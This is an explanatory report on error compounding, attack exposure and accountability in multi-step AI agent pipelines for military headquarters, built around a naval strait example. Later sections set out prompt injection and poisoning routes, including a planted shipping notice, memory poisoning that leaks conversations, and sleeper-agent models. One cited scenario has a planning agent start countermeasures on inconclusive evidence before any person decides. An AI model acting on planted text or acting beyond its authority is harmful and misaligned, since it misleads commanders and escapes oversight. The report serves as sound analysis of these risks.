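# Reliability and accountability risks of multi-step AI agent pipelines in military use

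## What a military agent pipeline is and what the objection says

A military agent pipeline is a chain of AI agents that gathers reports, assesses what they mean, proposes courses of action and drafts orders, work that a headquarters staff would otherwise do. Each agent works on the output of the one before it. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced a programme of this kind, Agent Network, in June 2026. Critics object that every added step creates another opportunity for error, attack or unwanted escalation, and that a long chain makes it harder to say who is answerable for the result. Supporters expect smaller headquarters to reach better decisions faster. Most of the relevant measurements come from civilian agents or simulations, not from military systems in use.

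### Agents, tools and orchestrators

An agent is an AI model, usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT, that has a goal, tools and memory and chooses its own next actions. "Agentic" has no agreed definition, but military writers describe much the same thing. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Matthew Strohmeyer of Scale AI are prominent advocates of agents in headquarters. Their *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (2025) defines an agent as a system that perceives its environment, reasons about it and acts to achieve specific goals. Scale AI, a company that does substantial business with the Pentagon, lists an agent's components as memory, tools and control logic.

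A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software runs it in a loop. The software sends the model a goal and a list of tools. The model returns either a finished answer or a request to use a tool, such as a search of a database of ship movements. The software runs the search, adds the result to the text so far and sends it all back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a finished answer or the software reaches a preset limit. Jensen and Strohmeyer cite ReAct, a method in which a model alternates written reasoning with tool calls, as one of the developments that turned language models into agents.

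An agent's tools determine what it can affect. A search tool only lets it read, while a tool that sends messages or edits a database lets it change things outside itself. Memory is a set of notes that the software stores and later gives back to the model, so that the agent can continue a task too long for one exchange. The software gives back mistaken notes along with correct ones. An orchestrator is the agent or program that splits a task, hands the parts to other agents and combines their results. An agent pipeline is a chain in which the output of one agent step becomes the input of the next. A step is one model call or tool call whose result is passed on. Some military authors, including Liikola and Blomvall (2025) in *Beyond Linear Planning*, prefer the broader term "multiagent system".

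A person using a chatbot types a question, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. Richard Farnell and Kira Coffey's *AI's New Frontier in War Planning* (Belfer Center, 2024) explains that a chatbot needs a separate prompt for each simple task, while an agent works through a series of tasks on its own towards a complex objective. In a pipeline, most outputs go first to another model, so a person is involved in fewer of the exchanges, and an officer may never see an odd sentence that they would have noticed in a chatbot's answer.

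An agent pipeline differs from the automation that armed forces have used for decades. A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote and processes the same input in the same way every time. An agent chooses its steps as it runs, so it can handle a report in a format that no programmer anticipated, but it can also do something unexpected with that report. Many pipelines combine the two, with a conventional program as the orchestrator and agents doing the parts that need language or judgement.

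An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. A pipeline may have no connection to a weapon. If it informs or recommends and a human formally decides, it is a decision support system. The last step can determine which kind of system it is. A pipeline that drafts an order for an officer to decide on is decision support, but it becomes part of an autonomous weapon if the same order goes straight to an armed drone.

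### What the Pentagon is fielding

The forerunner is Project Maven, which began in 2017 with the narrow aim of helping analysts who were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for signs of a threat. Its engineers built image-recognition models to flag objects of interest. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that good models had not been enough, because analysts still had to switch between eight disconnected screens (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). He concluded that the software should be built around the way people make decisions. The result, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines separate data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting.

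Maven's use grew quickly during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran. Stanley credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley later said this took 38 days, which works out at about 340 targets a day. Another official told the same conference that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000 in September. Neither official gave an error rate with these figures.

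Agent Network is meant to put agents into this kind of work. The Department of War (2026) set it up in a strategy memorandum of January 9 as one of seven "Pace-Setting Projects", covering work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the damage.) In the same memorandum, the department tells commanders to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment is the match between what a model does and what its users intend.

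The launch followed on June 25. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Stanley's office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), leads the work with the US Pacific, Southern and European Commands. The two named partners are Palantir, for the command-and-control software beneath Maven, and Lumbra, for orchestration. Perez, a reporter at the trade outlet MeriTalk, adds that the first uses are decision-making and predictive targeting, and that officials want one common network instead of separate tools for each unit.

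The department also says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. That assurance covers the end of the chain, but it does not address how much the agents decide earlier, when they pick which of thousands of reports counts as a critical development and which options a commander sees. Officials did not release the number of agents or steps, or any test results, with the announcement.

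Agents have spread much more widely on GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial AI models. Stanley's statement of May 2026 reports 1.2 million users and over 60,000 agents. By September, the portal had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Defense One article sponsored by Google, whose Gemini models were the first on the portal, puts the number of custom agents at more than half a million but does not define what counts as one. The work is often routine. When OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model joined Gemini there in August, cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, gave travel forms as an example of a workflow that staff could now hand over. An agent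 that fills in a form for the person who asked is not a pipeline, so the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of pipelines.

Army Cyber Command is planning something closer to a staff of agents. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reported in October that a task force there had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, in roles including network analyst.

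### The case for agent staffs

Most armies still divide a headquarters into numbered sections for functions such as personnel, intelligence, operations and logistics, an arrangement Napoleon would recognise. Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that these staffs have become too large and too slow. In Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures*, Jensen adds that a sprawling command post is easy to find and hit, as Russia's loss of static headquarters in Ukraine has shown. A contributor to Military Strategy Magazine also cites the need to disperse command posts and decide faster.

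Agents are supposed to take over routine staff work, so that a headquarters needs fewer people, and to turn intelligence into recommendations in minutes instead of days. They would also let a commander examine more alternatives, since producing another version of a plan takes little extra effort. Jensen and Strohmeyer give the example of a commander who has one cluster of agents plan a defence that channels the enemy into prepared ground, while another plans a spoiling attack with long-range fires. The commander can then compare two worked-out plans, where a human staff might have had time for only one.

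They describe three possible designs, all of which contain pipelines. In the Networked Staff, each section keeps its own agent and a few human experts, and the intelligence agent's estimate goes directly to the agent that plans fires. In the Relational Staff, clusters of agents run complete planning cycles, and a human "switcher" chooses among the results. In the Adaptive Staff, planning agents and operations agents revise a plan continuously while people steer.

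The team gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude a library of over 200 texts on doctrine, history and theory and asked them to rate each design against three Chinese campaigns: a blockade, a missile strike and a landing. Officers discussed the output in three workshops of about ten people each. The Adaptive Staff had the highest mean score, 4.39, compared with 3.90 for the Relational and 3.59 for the Networked.

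This is thin support for the claim that agent staffs outperform human ones. Jensen and Strohmeyer had language models grade descriptions of three staff designs, but they did not run any agent staffs or include the existing kind of staff in the comparison. They list as a key finding that the Adaptive Staff scored highest across all scenarios, but their appendix shows the Relational Staff ahead in the landing scenario, by 4.60 to 4.23. The Adaptive Staff's three scenario scores also average 4.23, not the published 4.39, although the same calculation reproduces the published totals for the other two designs. Jensen and Strohmeyer reasonably call their results illustrative and ask above all for a long campaign of experiments.

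The report also comes from people with a stake in the answer. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, CSIS's summary of the work, Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge support from the CDAO, which now leads Agent Network. Strohmeyer once ran experiments for that office and is now director of agentic warfare and strategy at Scale AI, whose Donovan platform the team used for the study. These ties do not make the argument wrong, and the case that large headquarters are slow and vulnerable does not depend on the scoring.

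### A running example

Suppose a naval headquarters is responsible for a busy strait. A friendly supply ship is passing through at night when an unidentified vessel changes course towards it. The headquarters has a 20-step pipeline for such events.

| Stage | Steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Collect reports | 1–5 | The orchestrator splits up the task (1); agents pull radar and ship-transponder data (2), summarise intercepted radio traffic (3), describe a satellite image (4) and read public shipping notices (5) |
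| Fuse tracks | 6–9 | Agents remove duplicate reports (6), match the remaining ones to vessels (7), assign each vessel an identity (8) and write a single track with position, course and speed (9) |
| Assess intent | 10–12 | Agents look up the vessel's past behaviour (10), weigh possible explanations for the turn (11) and write an assessment (12) |
| Generate options | 13–16 | Agents check which friendly forces are available (13), draft courses of action (14), compare them with the rules of engagement (15) and rank them (16) |
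| Draft the tasking order | 17–20 | Agents turn an option into an order (17), fill in units, times and coordinates (18), check the order for consistency (19) and place it in the outgoing queue (20) |

The same 20 steps can run with or without people making decisions along the way. The headquarters could use the chain for advice, with the commander choosing an option after step 16 and a watch officer releasing the order after step 20. It could also let the chain act on its own by running to the end and transmitting the order to an uncrewed patrol boat.

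### The objection in four premises

When Agent Network launched, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reported that concerns persisted about the power and governance of software agents. The objection to long pipelines in particular rests on four premises. One may hold where another fails, and advocates of agent staffs concede part of each.

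The first premise is that each step can err and pass the error on. Language models hallucinate, meaning that they present false or unsupported statements as fact. If step 8 mistakes a fishing vessel for a hostile patrol craft, the next twelve steps can all work correctly and still produce an order based on that mistake. Jensen and Strohmeyer accept that hallucination is a reasonable concern when people cannot see a model's reasoning. But human staffs pass errors on too, and Jensen and Strohmeyer borrow the sociologist Bruno Latour's idea that maps, estimates and orders carry their makers' biases and hide the reasoning behind them. Some steps in a pipeline also exist to catch mistakes, as step 19 does in the example. The premise therefore depends on errors surviving the later steps more often than they would in the staff that the pipeline replaces.

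Second, each step gives an attacker another way in. Step 5 reads shipping notices that anyone can post. A notice could contain a hidden instruction to treat a certain vessel as harmless, and the model may follow it. This attack is known as prompt injection. Jensen and Strohmeyer write that linking every staff function in a decentralised web "expands the attack surface". Government cyber-security agencies have issued joint guidance on agents. The added risk depends on what the step reads and which later steps rely on its output.

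The third premise is that a wrong output can lead to a provocative or irreversible act before anyone catches it. *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* (Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer, 2025), which supports the technology, imagines a scene that shows how this might happen. A logistics agent detects odd commodity prices and alerts an intelligence agent and a planning agent. The intelligence agent finds the evidence inconclusive, but the planning agent continues. Within minutes it warns the human planners and simultaneously prompts other AI systems to begin national-level countermeasures. The three writers, two of them Scale AI executives who declare a commercial interest, present the scene as an example of readiness. A critic would point out that the planning agent acted despite the inconclusive evidence and did not wait for a person before prompting countermeasures. In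 their later report, Jensen and Strohmeyer cite the restraint of Soviet submarine commanders in the Cuban Missile Crisis and call human judgement an irreplaceable safeguard in the first, unstable phase of a blockade, though they still prefer the faster Adaptive Staff overall.

The last premise is that each step makes it less clear who is accountable. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain an act and bear its consequences. If the patrol boat fires on the fishing vessel, those who might be accountable include the officer who released the order, the commander who approved the pipeline, the team that set up step 8 and the company that supplied the model. A contributor to War on the Rocks warns that too much automated analysis "breaks the chain of accountability" and leaves a staff unable to explain how it reached a conclusion. The January strategy promises a "single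 accountable" leader for each Pace-Setting Project, but that person is accountable for delivering the programme on time, not for individual orders.

Three remedies are often proposed. Logging means recording the inputs and outputs of every step so that investigators can reconstruct how an order came about. Bounded autonomy means letting agents act freely only within limits enforced outside the model, for example by giving the pipeline no tool that can transmit an order. Human checkpoints stop the pipeline until a person approves, changes or rejects its output. Only testing can show whether these measures work in a particular pipeline, and the Department of War has promised rigorous testing of Agent Network.

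## How errors accumulate from step to step

The argument that long pipelines are unreliable usually starts by multiplying the success rates of the individual steps. This calculation is sound if errors are independent and never corrected, but with real agents, some mistakes lead to more mistakes and some are removed by checks.

### The product rule

Let r be the probability that a step gives a correct output when its input is correct. A chain of two steps succeeds only if both are correct, which has probability r × r. Each further step multiplies this probability by r, so a chain of n steps succeeds with probability rⁿ.

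The naval headquarters in the running example has a 20-step chain. If each step is right 99% of the time, the whole chain is right with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. A 100-step chain would be right only about 37% of the time. For the 20-step chain to be right 99% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 2,000 runs.

The formula also gives the longest chain that can meet a required chance of success, s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write this length as n = ln s / ln r, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 50% chance of success, a chain can have about 69 steps if r is 0.99 and about 693 if r is 0.999. The AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar reasoning in a 2023 debate to argue that language models, which build an answer piece by piece, are "doomed". Sinha and colleagues are more hopeful. They conclude from the same formula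 that once steps are reliable, a small improvement in each one makes a much longer chain possible.

Both conclusions assume that every step is equally reliable, that the chance of an error at one step does not depend on what happened at the others, that any error ruins the final result, and that no later step corrects an error. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only to illustrate the mathematics, and their experiments contradict some of them.

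### Unequal steps and harmless errors

Some steps are much harder than others. Removing duplicate reports (step 6) takes less judgement than explaining why a vessel turned (step 11). The chain's success rate is the product of the steps' individual reliabilities, so one weak step can account for most of the failures. If step 11 is right 80% of the time and the other nineteen steps are right 99.9% of the time, the chain succeeds 78% of the time. Making the other nineteen steps perfect would raise this only to 80%, while improving step 11 alone to 95% would raise it to 93%.

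Not every error changes the final order. If the agent at step 3 misspells a ship's name in its summary of radio traffic, the order may come out the same. If only half of all errors affect the order, a 1% error rate per step has the effect of a 0.5% rate, and a 20-step chain succeeds 90% of the time instead of 82%.

The more worrying errors change the result without making any later step look wrong. In *World Model Science*, a paper for a conference in May 2027, Song and Cai looked for these errors in agents that answered research questions, served simulated customers and solved puzzles. They used each agent's record to infer its picture of the task, then scored how well that picture matched the true state and whether each action was valid in its immediate setting. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, the average gap between the two scores reached 0.857 out of 1 at the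 points where agents drew intermediate conclusions. The agents' actions at those points were valid, but their picture of the task was mostly wrong.

Mistaking the fishing vessel in the strait for a patrol craft at step 8 would be an error of this kind. Studies of failed runs suggest that the error often occurs early, leaving many later steps to build on it.

### When one error leads to another

Sinha and colleagues tested whether reliability stays constant from turn to turn, using a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But for Qwen3-32B, the best of this group, the chance of having made no errors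 fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would still have been 86% after 15 turns.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation record with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. They scored only the addition on that turn, so starting from a wrong total did not count against the model. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone lowered accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make new mistakes when its own past mistakes are in the record.

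Using larger models did not solve the problem. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record of earlier turns was free of errors, but did worse when it contained them. This may be because training teaches a language model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes includes another mistake.

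When Qwen3 models reasoned at length before answering, in what is called "thinking" mode, their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. For models without this mode, hiding the earlier answers also reduced self-conditioning, but telling them to check their own work did not fully solve it. Leading models now generally reason before answering, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller danger than it was for the models of early 2025.

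Correct reasoning in later steps does not make the final answer right if an earlier step was wrong. If a thinking model starts from a wrong total and adds the next number correctly, the total stays wrong. An agent at step 12 could likewise reason correctly from a false identification made at step 8 and reach a wrong conclusion.

Self-conditioning also makes errors cluster. At 99% reliability per step, 20-step runs contain an average of 0.2 errors each. If the errors are independent, 18% of runs contain at least one. If they always come in bunches of five, only 4% of runs contain any, but each of those runs contains at least five. Evaluators therefore cannot tell from an average error rate whether a pipeline has frequent small failures or rare large ones.

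Agents' errors seem to cluster. Song and Cai found that errors in a simulated retail service task bunched together more than independent errors would. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, concludes that independent compounding is "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". One of its examples is Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a very long time. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it had a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. The meltdowns showed no clear link to the model reaching the limit on how much text it could process at once. Researchers cannot yet reliably predict what triggers them, which also makes such systems hard to test.

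Occasional severe failures are in some ways harder for a military user to manage than steady decline. A watch officer who has seen fifty good runs has less reason to expect that the next will be badly wrong than one who sees small errors every night and has learned to check the pipeline's work.

### Catching and repairing errors

The product rule leaves out repair, but it is easy to add. Suppose that a check follows each step and repairs a share c of the errors. The output of a step is then right if the step was right at first, which has probability r, or if it was wrong and the check repaired it, which has probability (1 − r)c. Each checked step therefore has reliability r + (1 − r)c, and a chain of n steps succeeds with probability [r + (1 − r)c]ⁿ.

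A check can also introduce errors. If it wrongly changes a share f of the correct outputs, the reliability becomes r(1 − f) + (1 − r)c. The table shows the effect on steps that are right 99% of the time.

| Check after each step | Reliability per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 82% | 37% |
| Repairs half of all errors | 99.5% | 90% | 61% |
| Repairs 90% of errors | 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
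| Repairs 90% of errors but spoils 1% of correct outputs | 98.9% | 80% | 33% |

The check in the last row catches nine in ten errors but still makes the chain slightly less reliable than having no check. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so making even a small share of the correct ones wrong cancels the benefit. A check that only flags outputs is safer in this respect, because a false alarm causes a delay instead of an error. The same formula applies to human review, using the reviewer's catch rate under time pressure.

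Asking a model to review its own answer is the easiest check, but the evidence that it works is poor. Chen and colleagues report that models without outside information do not reliably improve their reasoning this way and sometimes make it worse. In one comparison of three models, GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and repaired 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model answered 94% correctly but repaired only 16.7%. One proposed explanation is that strong models make fewer errors, but the errors they do make lie deeper in the reasoning. If so, better models will need outside checks at least as much as weaker ones.

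Checks work better when they compare the answer with a separate source. Step 19 in the naval pipeline reviews the order for consistency, but an order to stop the wrong vessel can be consistent. Comparing step 8's identification with data from a second sensor or a ship register is more likely to expose the mistake.

Another option is to attempt each step three times and take the majority answer. If the attempts are independent and each is right 99% of the time, at least two will be wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. This would raise the success rate of a 20-step chain from 82% to 99.4%.

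*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that divides a task into the smallest possible subtasks, corrects errors at each one and discards answers whose form suggests a mistake. It was tested on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. For each move, MAKER collected answers until one led the others by a set number of votes. Without error correction, a system that was 99% reliable at each step would have effectively no chance of getting a million steps in a row right.

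The same paper argues that a single model call also becomes less likely to be right as it grows longer, so leaving a task undivided does not prevent errors from accumulating. If the headquarters gave all 20 jobs to one agent in one request, the agent would still have to make the same judgements, but they would be hidden inside a single step.

Voting fails, however, when the attempts share a mistake. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) compared the Tower of Hanoi with Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces on a row must swap places. Errors were rare at every step of the Tower of Hanoi. In Checkers Jumping, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most moves but were wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. Extra votes do not help on those hard moves because the models keep producing the same wrong answer.

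Pushkin and Abbé's remedy was to have the model work out eight moves ahead whenever its first answers differed, so that a bad move could be detected from its consequences. With this method, o4-mini solved puzzles of up to 195 moves, while working strictly one move at a time failed beyond 143. Different models also tended to have difficulty with different moves, which suggests that voting would work better with a mix of models than with copies of one.

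These experiments show that long chains of model calls can work, but errors in puzzles are unusually easy to correct because each move has a definite right answer and a program can compare two answers exactly. Steps 2 and 18 of the naval pipeline, which fetch data and fill in coordinates, are somewhat similar, but step 11 is not. If five copies of a model all mistake a certain type of fishing vessel for a patrol craft, or all misread a turn as hostile, they will vote unanimously for the wrong answer.

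### What the 17-fold figure measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Google Research, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is one of the more careful comparisons of agent designs. It reported that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while agents under an orchestrator amplified them 4.4 times. These figures do not mean that wrong results became 17 or 4 times as common.

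The researchers gave five designs the same tools, instructions and computing budget. One was a single agent. In the "independent" design, several agents worked in parallel without communicating, and the system merged their results. The "centralised" design added an orchestrator that checked the agents' work. The other two let agents debate one another, one with an orchestrator and one without. The revised version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, design and task across six sets of test tasks.

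The original version defined error amplification as a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's. The study's own success rates rule out a value of 17.2 under that definition. Single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time and so failed 53.4% of the time, which means that even a team that always failed would have a ratio below 1.9. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time, a ratio of 1.18, and centralised teams failed 53.7% of the time, a ratio of about 1.

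A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) supports the same conclusion. If n agents handle separate subtasks and any surviving error ruins the result, the group can fail at most n times as often as one agent. Most of the teams that Kim and colleagues tested had three or four agents, far fewer than a 17-fold increase would require. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* nevertheless quotes the 17.2 and 4.4 figures beside the theorem without noting the conflict.

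The 2026 revision of the study separates two measures. The task-level measure, which compares wrong results, is about 1.1 to 1.3. The 17.2 and 4.4 figures now belong to a "trace-level" measure, which the team calculates from the text that agents produce while they work. It reflects extra computational work, not wrong answers. In the revised analysis, this measure did not significantly predict how well a system performed (p = 0.658; the usual threshold is 0.05). The paper still attributes the 17.2 figure to individual mistakes cascading to the final output, but the success rates do not support this explanation.

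Independent agents also work side by side, so even a valid figure for them would be weak evidence about a chain. The study's comparison between kinds of task is more useful. In PlanCraft, a Minecraft planning test, each action changes the materials available for the next. A single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, a centralised team 28.2% and an independent team 17.0%. In financial analysis, where agents could examine revenue, costs and competitors separately, a centralised team did better than a single agent, succeeding 63.1% of the time compared with 34.9%.

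The fixed computing budget probably explains part of the loss in PlanCraft, because agents that used it for messages had less left for reasoning. A headquarters could buy more computing. Even so, the results are a reason to use separate agents to collect reports at steps 2 to 5, which can happen in parallel, and to be more cautious about dividing the later assessment and planning, because each judgement there depends on the last.

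### How long models can work without error

The best-known measurements of how long a task AI models can complete come from METR, a research organisation that evaluates them. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for 14 models, based on a larger set of tasks. In METR's original data, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

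GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. By late 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Measurements on tasks that long are much less certain. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest. It described its margins of error as "still very wide".

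A programmer can use a model that succeeds half of the time, because they can run the code and discard the failures, but a watch officer cannot test a tasking order this way. For tasking orders, the relevant measure is the length of task that the model completes correctly at least 99% of the time, which may be far shorter than the length it completes half of the time.

Under the product rule, n = ln s / ln r, so the 50% horizon is ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or 69, times as long as the 99% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have a 99% horizon of about seven minutes. This figure is extrapolated, not measured, and the true value could be higher or lower. For GPT-5, the rule would predict an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's estimate was 25 minutes, so reliability fell sooner as tasks got longer than the rule implies. A set of 31 long tasks is too small to test reliability at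 the 99% level, since a single failure among them is a failure rate of 3%.

Measuring task length in steps instead of hours leads to a similar conclusion. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could complete in one go with at least 80% success. GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120. Under the product rule, a model that can complete 2,176 steps with 80% success can complete only about 98 with 99% success. Newer models would presumably do better, but each step in this test, looking up a number and adding it, is far easier than judging what a vessel intends.

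Time horizons show that models can take on longer and longer work, but not that a 20-step military pipeline is reliable enough to run unchecked. They also do not show that such a pipeline must be unreliable, because if its steps are short and checked separately, no model has to work for eight hours without a mistake.

### Human staffs are chains too

Officers also make mistakes and pass them on, so the fair comparison for a pipeline is the staff it would replace. The US Air Force has compared people with software in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments.

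In DASH-2, people and AI tools had to plan how to strike a given set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. That is about 400 times as fast per plan, but not all of the AI plans would have worked. The official account, Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people after two weeks of development.

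According to the account, a single change to one tool's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so one fault caused at least two-thirds of its invalid recommendations. Engineers can remove many errors by correcting such a fault, but until somebody finds it, the software repeats it quickly. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. If 70% of recommendations are valid, about three in ten are not, and somebody has to work out which. This checking may take up some of the time that the software saves in planning.

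The DASH-3 results looked even better. According to Nellis Air Force Base, 97% of the best AI system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options met the same standard. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, said the team had observed no hallucinations. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with other recent Air Force tests, in which experimental planning software made subtle errors.

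The comparison of 97% with 48% favors the machines because it measures the best system against human performance in general. It would be fairer to compare the best system with the best people, or average performance on both sides. Even so, if only about half of the options that people produce under time pressure are viable, critics cannot treat a human staff as a reliable standard that agents fall short of.

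Neither experiment tested a whole chain. In DASH-2, the participants received their targets at the start, so no errors could come from misidentifying them. The task resembled steps 13 to 16 of the naval pipeline, where agents generate options, and left out the earlier steps of collecting and assessing reports. The results support using software to generate options, but they provide much less evidence about a pipeline that also decides what the options should be about.

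People and agents may also differ in how they repair mistakes. Members of a human staff have different training and experience, and an operations officer who doubts an intelligence assessment can telephone the person who wrote it. Agents that run on the same model may share its blind spots. Human staffs also have weaknesses, including fatigue and deference to rank, and DASH did not measure how well human staffs or agent pipelines recover from an error introduced several steps earlier. Measuring that would be the most useful experiment for settling this part of the dispute.

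### In what sense steps multiply error

The product rule multiplies the steps' success rates. When each step's risk of failure is small, the chain's overall risk is close to the sum of those risks. Twenty steps with a 1% risk each have a combined risk of 18%, compared with 20% by simple addition, and a twenty-first such step would lower the chain's success rate by less than one percentage point. Errors multiply in the everyday sense only when one mistake causes others, as in self-conditioning.

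When error rates are low, the risk that a chain fails is roughly n(1 − r)(1 − c), where n is the number of steps, 1 − r is the error rate of each step, and 1 − c is the share of errors that go unrepaired. Adding steps raises the risk if the other two quantities stay the same. But engineers often add steps to reduce those quantities, either by dividing a hard job into easier ones or by checking an answer against new information.

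If the headquarters added a step after step 8 of the naval pipeline to check the vessel's identity against a second sensor, the chain would have 21 steps and would probably be safer. If it instead added an agent at the end to reword the order, the chain would also have 21 steps, but with one more chance to introduce an error and no better chance of catching the mistaken identity.

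## How an attack on one step reaches the others

A compromise differs from an accidental error because an adversary causes it and chooses which step goes wrong, when, and in whose favour. A pipeline that identifies 99% of vessels correctly in tests may still misidentify the one vessel about which a hostile navy has prepared a false report. Error rates measured without an adversary therefore cannot predict how a pipeline will perform under attack.

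### Why planted text can steer a model

Prompt injection works because an agent's instructions and the documents it reads reach the model as one text. The model has no firm way to separate instructions from information, so a sentence hidden in a document can have the same effect as a sentence from the user. For example, a recruiter's AI assistant might approve a candidate because the CV contains hidden text telling it to.

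SQL injection is a similar attack on databases, in which someone types database commands into a web form meant for a name or address. Developers can prevent it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no such separation and that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. He calls the models "inherently confusable". Developers can train a model to give priority to its user's instructions, mark which passages are data, or filter out suspicious text. These measures make attacks harder, but an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

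### Four routes into a pipeline

An attacker can inject text through a retrieved report without access to the headquarters' computers, by placing it where an agent may read it, such as in a public notice, a web page or an email. The agent's search must then select that text from everything else available. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) treats this as a separate part of the attack.

Poisoning corrupts something that the pipeline keeps and reuses, such as an agent's memory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, describes a flaw in ChatGPT's app for Mac computers. A malicious document or website could plant instructions in the app's long-term memory that made it send the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. Attackers can also poison a model's training data. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI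 Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military AI, warn of "sleeper agents", models that behave normally in tests but act against their operators when triggered. They cite research suggesting that such behaviour can survive standard safety measures. If a headquarters ran all 20 steps on one poisoned model, every step would carry the flaw.

A compromised tool can feed false data or hidden instructions to an agent. An attacker might break into the company that supplies a mapping service, or publish a malicious tool with a name similar to a genuine one. The agent may then treat the tool's output as more trustworthy than a web page, although the attacker controls both.

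The last route is to misuse an agent that is working as designed. Someone asks the agent to do something that they lack permission to do themselves, and the agent does it with its own permissions. Security engineers call such an agent a "confused deputy". The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which five other government cyber agencies co-wrote in 2026, gives an example. An organisation lets an agent write to any file so that it can install software updates. An insider who is not in the IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting records that the insider had no authority to delete.

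### A planted notice in the strait

Suppose that the vessel approaching the supply ship is a hostile patrol craft, and that its navy has posted a false shipping notice describing it as a fishing boat with a damaged rudder. When the agent at step 5 opens the notice, it can see that the notice comes from a public website and that nobody has checked it. The agent then summarizes the notice as "fishing boat, steering trouble." The agent at step 6 receives this summary as another agent's finding, in the same format as the radar summary, so the claim no longer looks like outside data.

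The later steps hide its origin further. Step 6 finds that the notice matches the vessel's transponder signal, which the crew controls, and merges the two, so one deception looks like two sources that confirm each other. Step 8 records the vessel as a fishing boat, and step 9 adds that identity to the track beside its radar position. By step 11, the agent that weighs explanations for the turn takes the identity as given, and steering trouble is the obvious explanation. After step 16, the commander sees a list of options with "keep watching" at the top and no sign that the ranking depends on a public notice.

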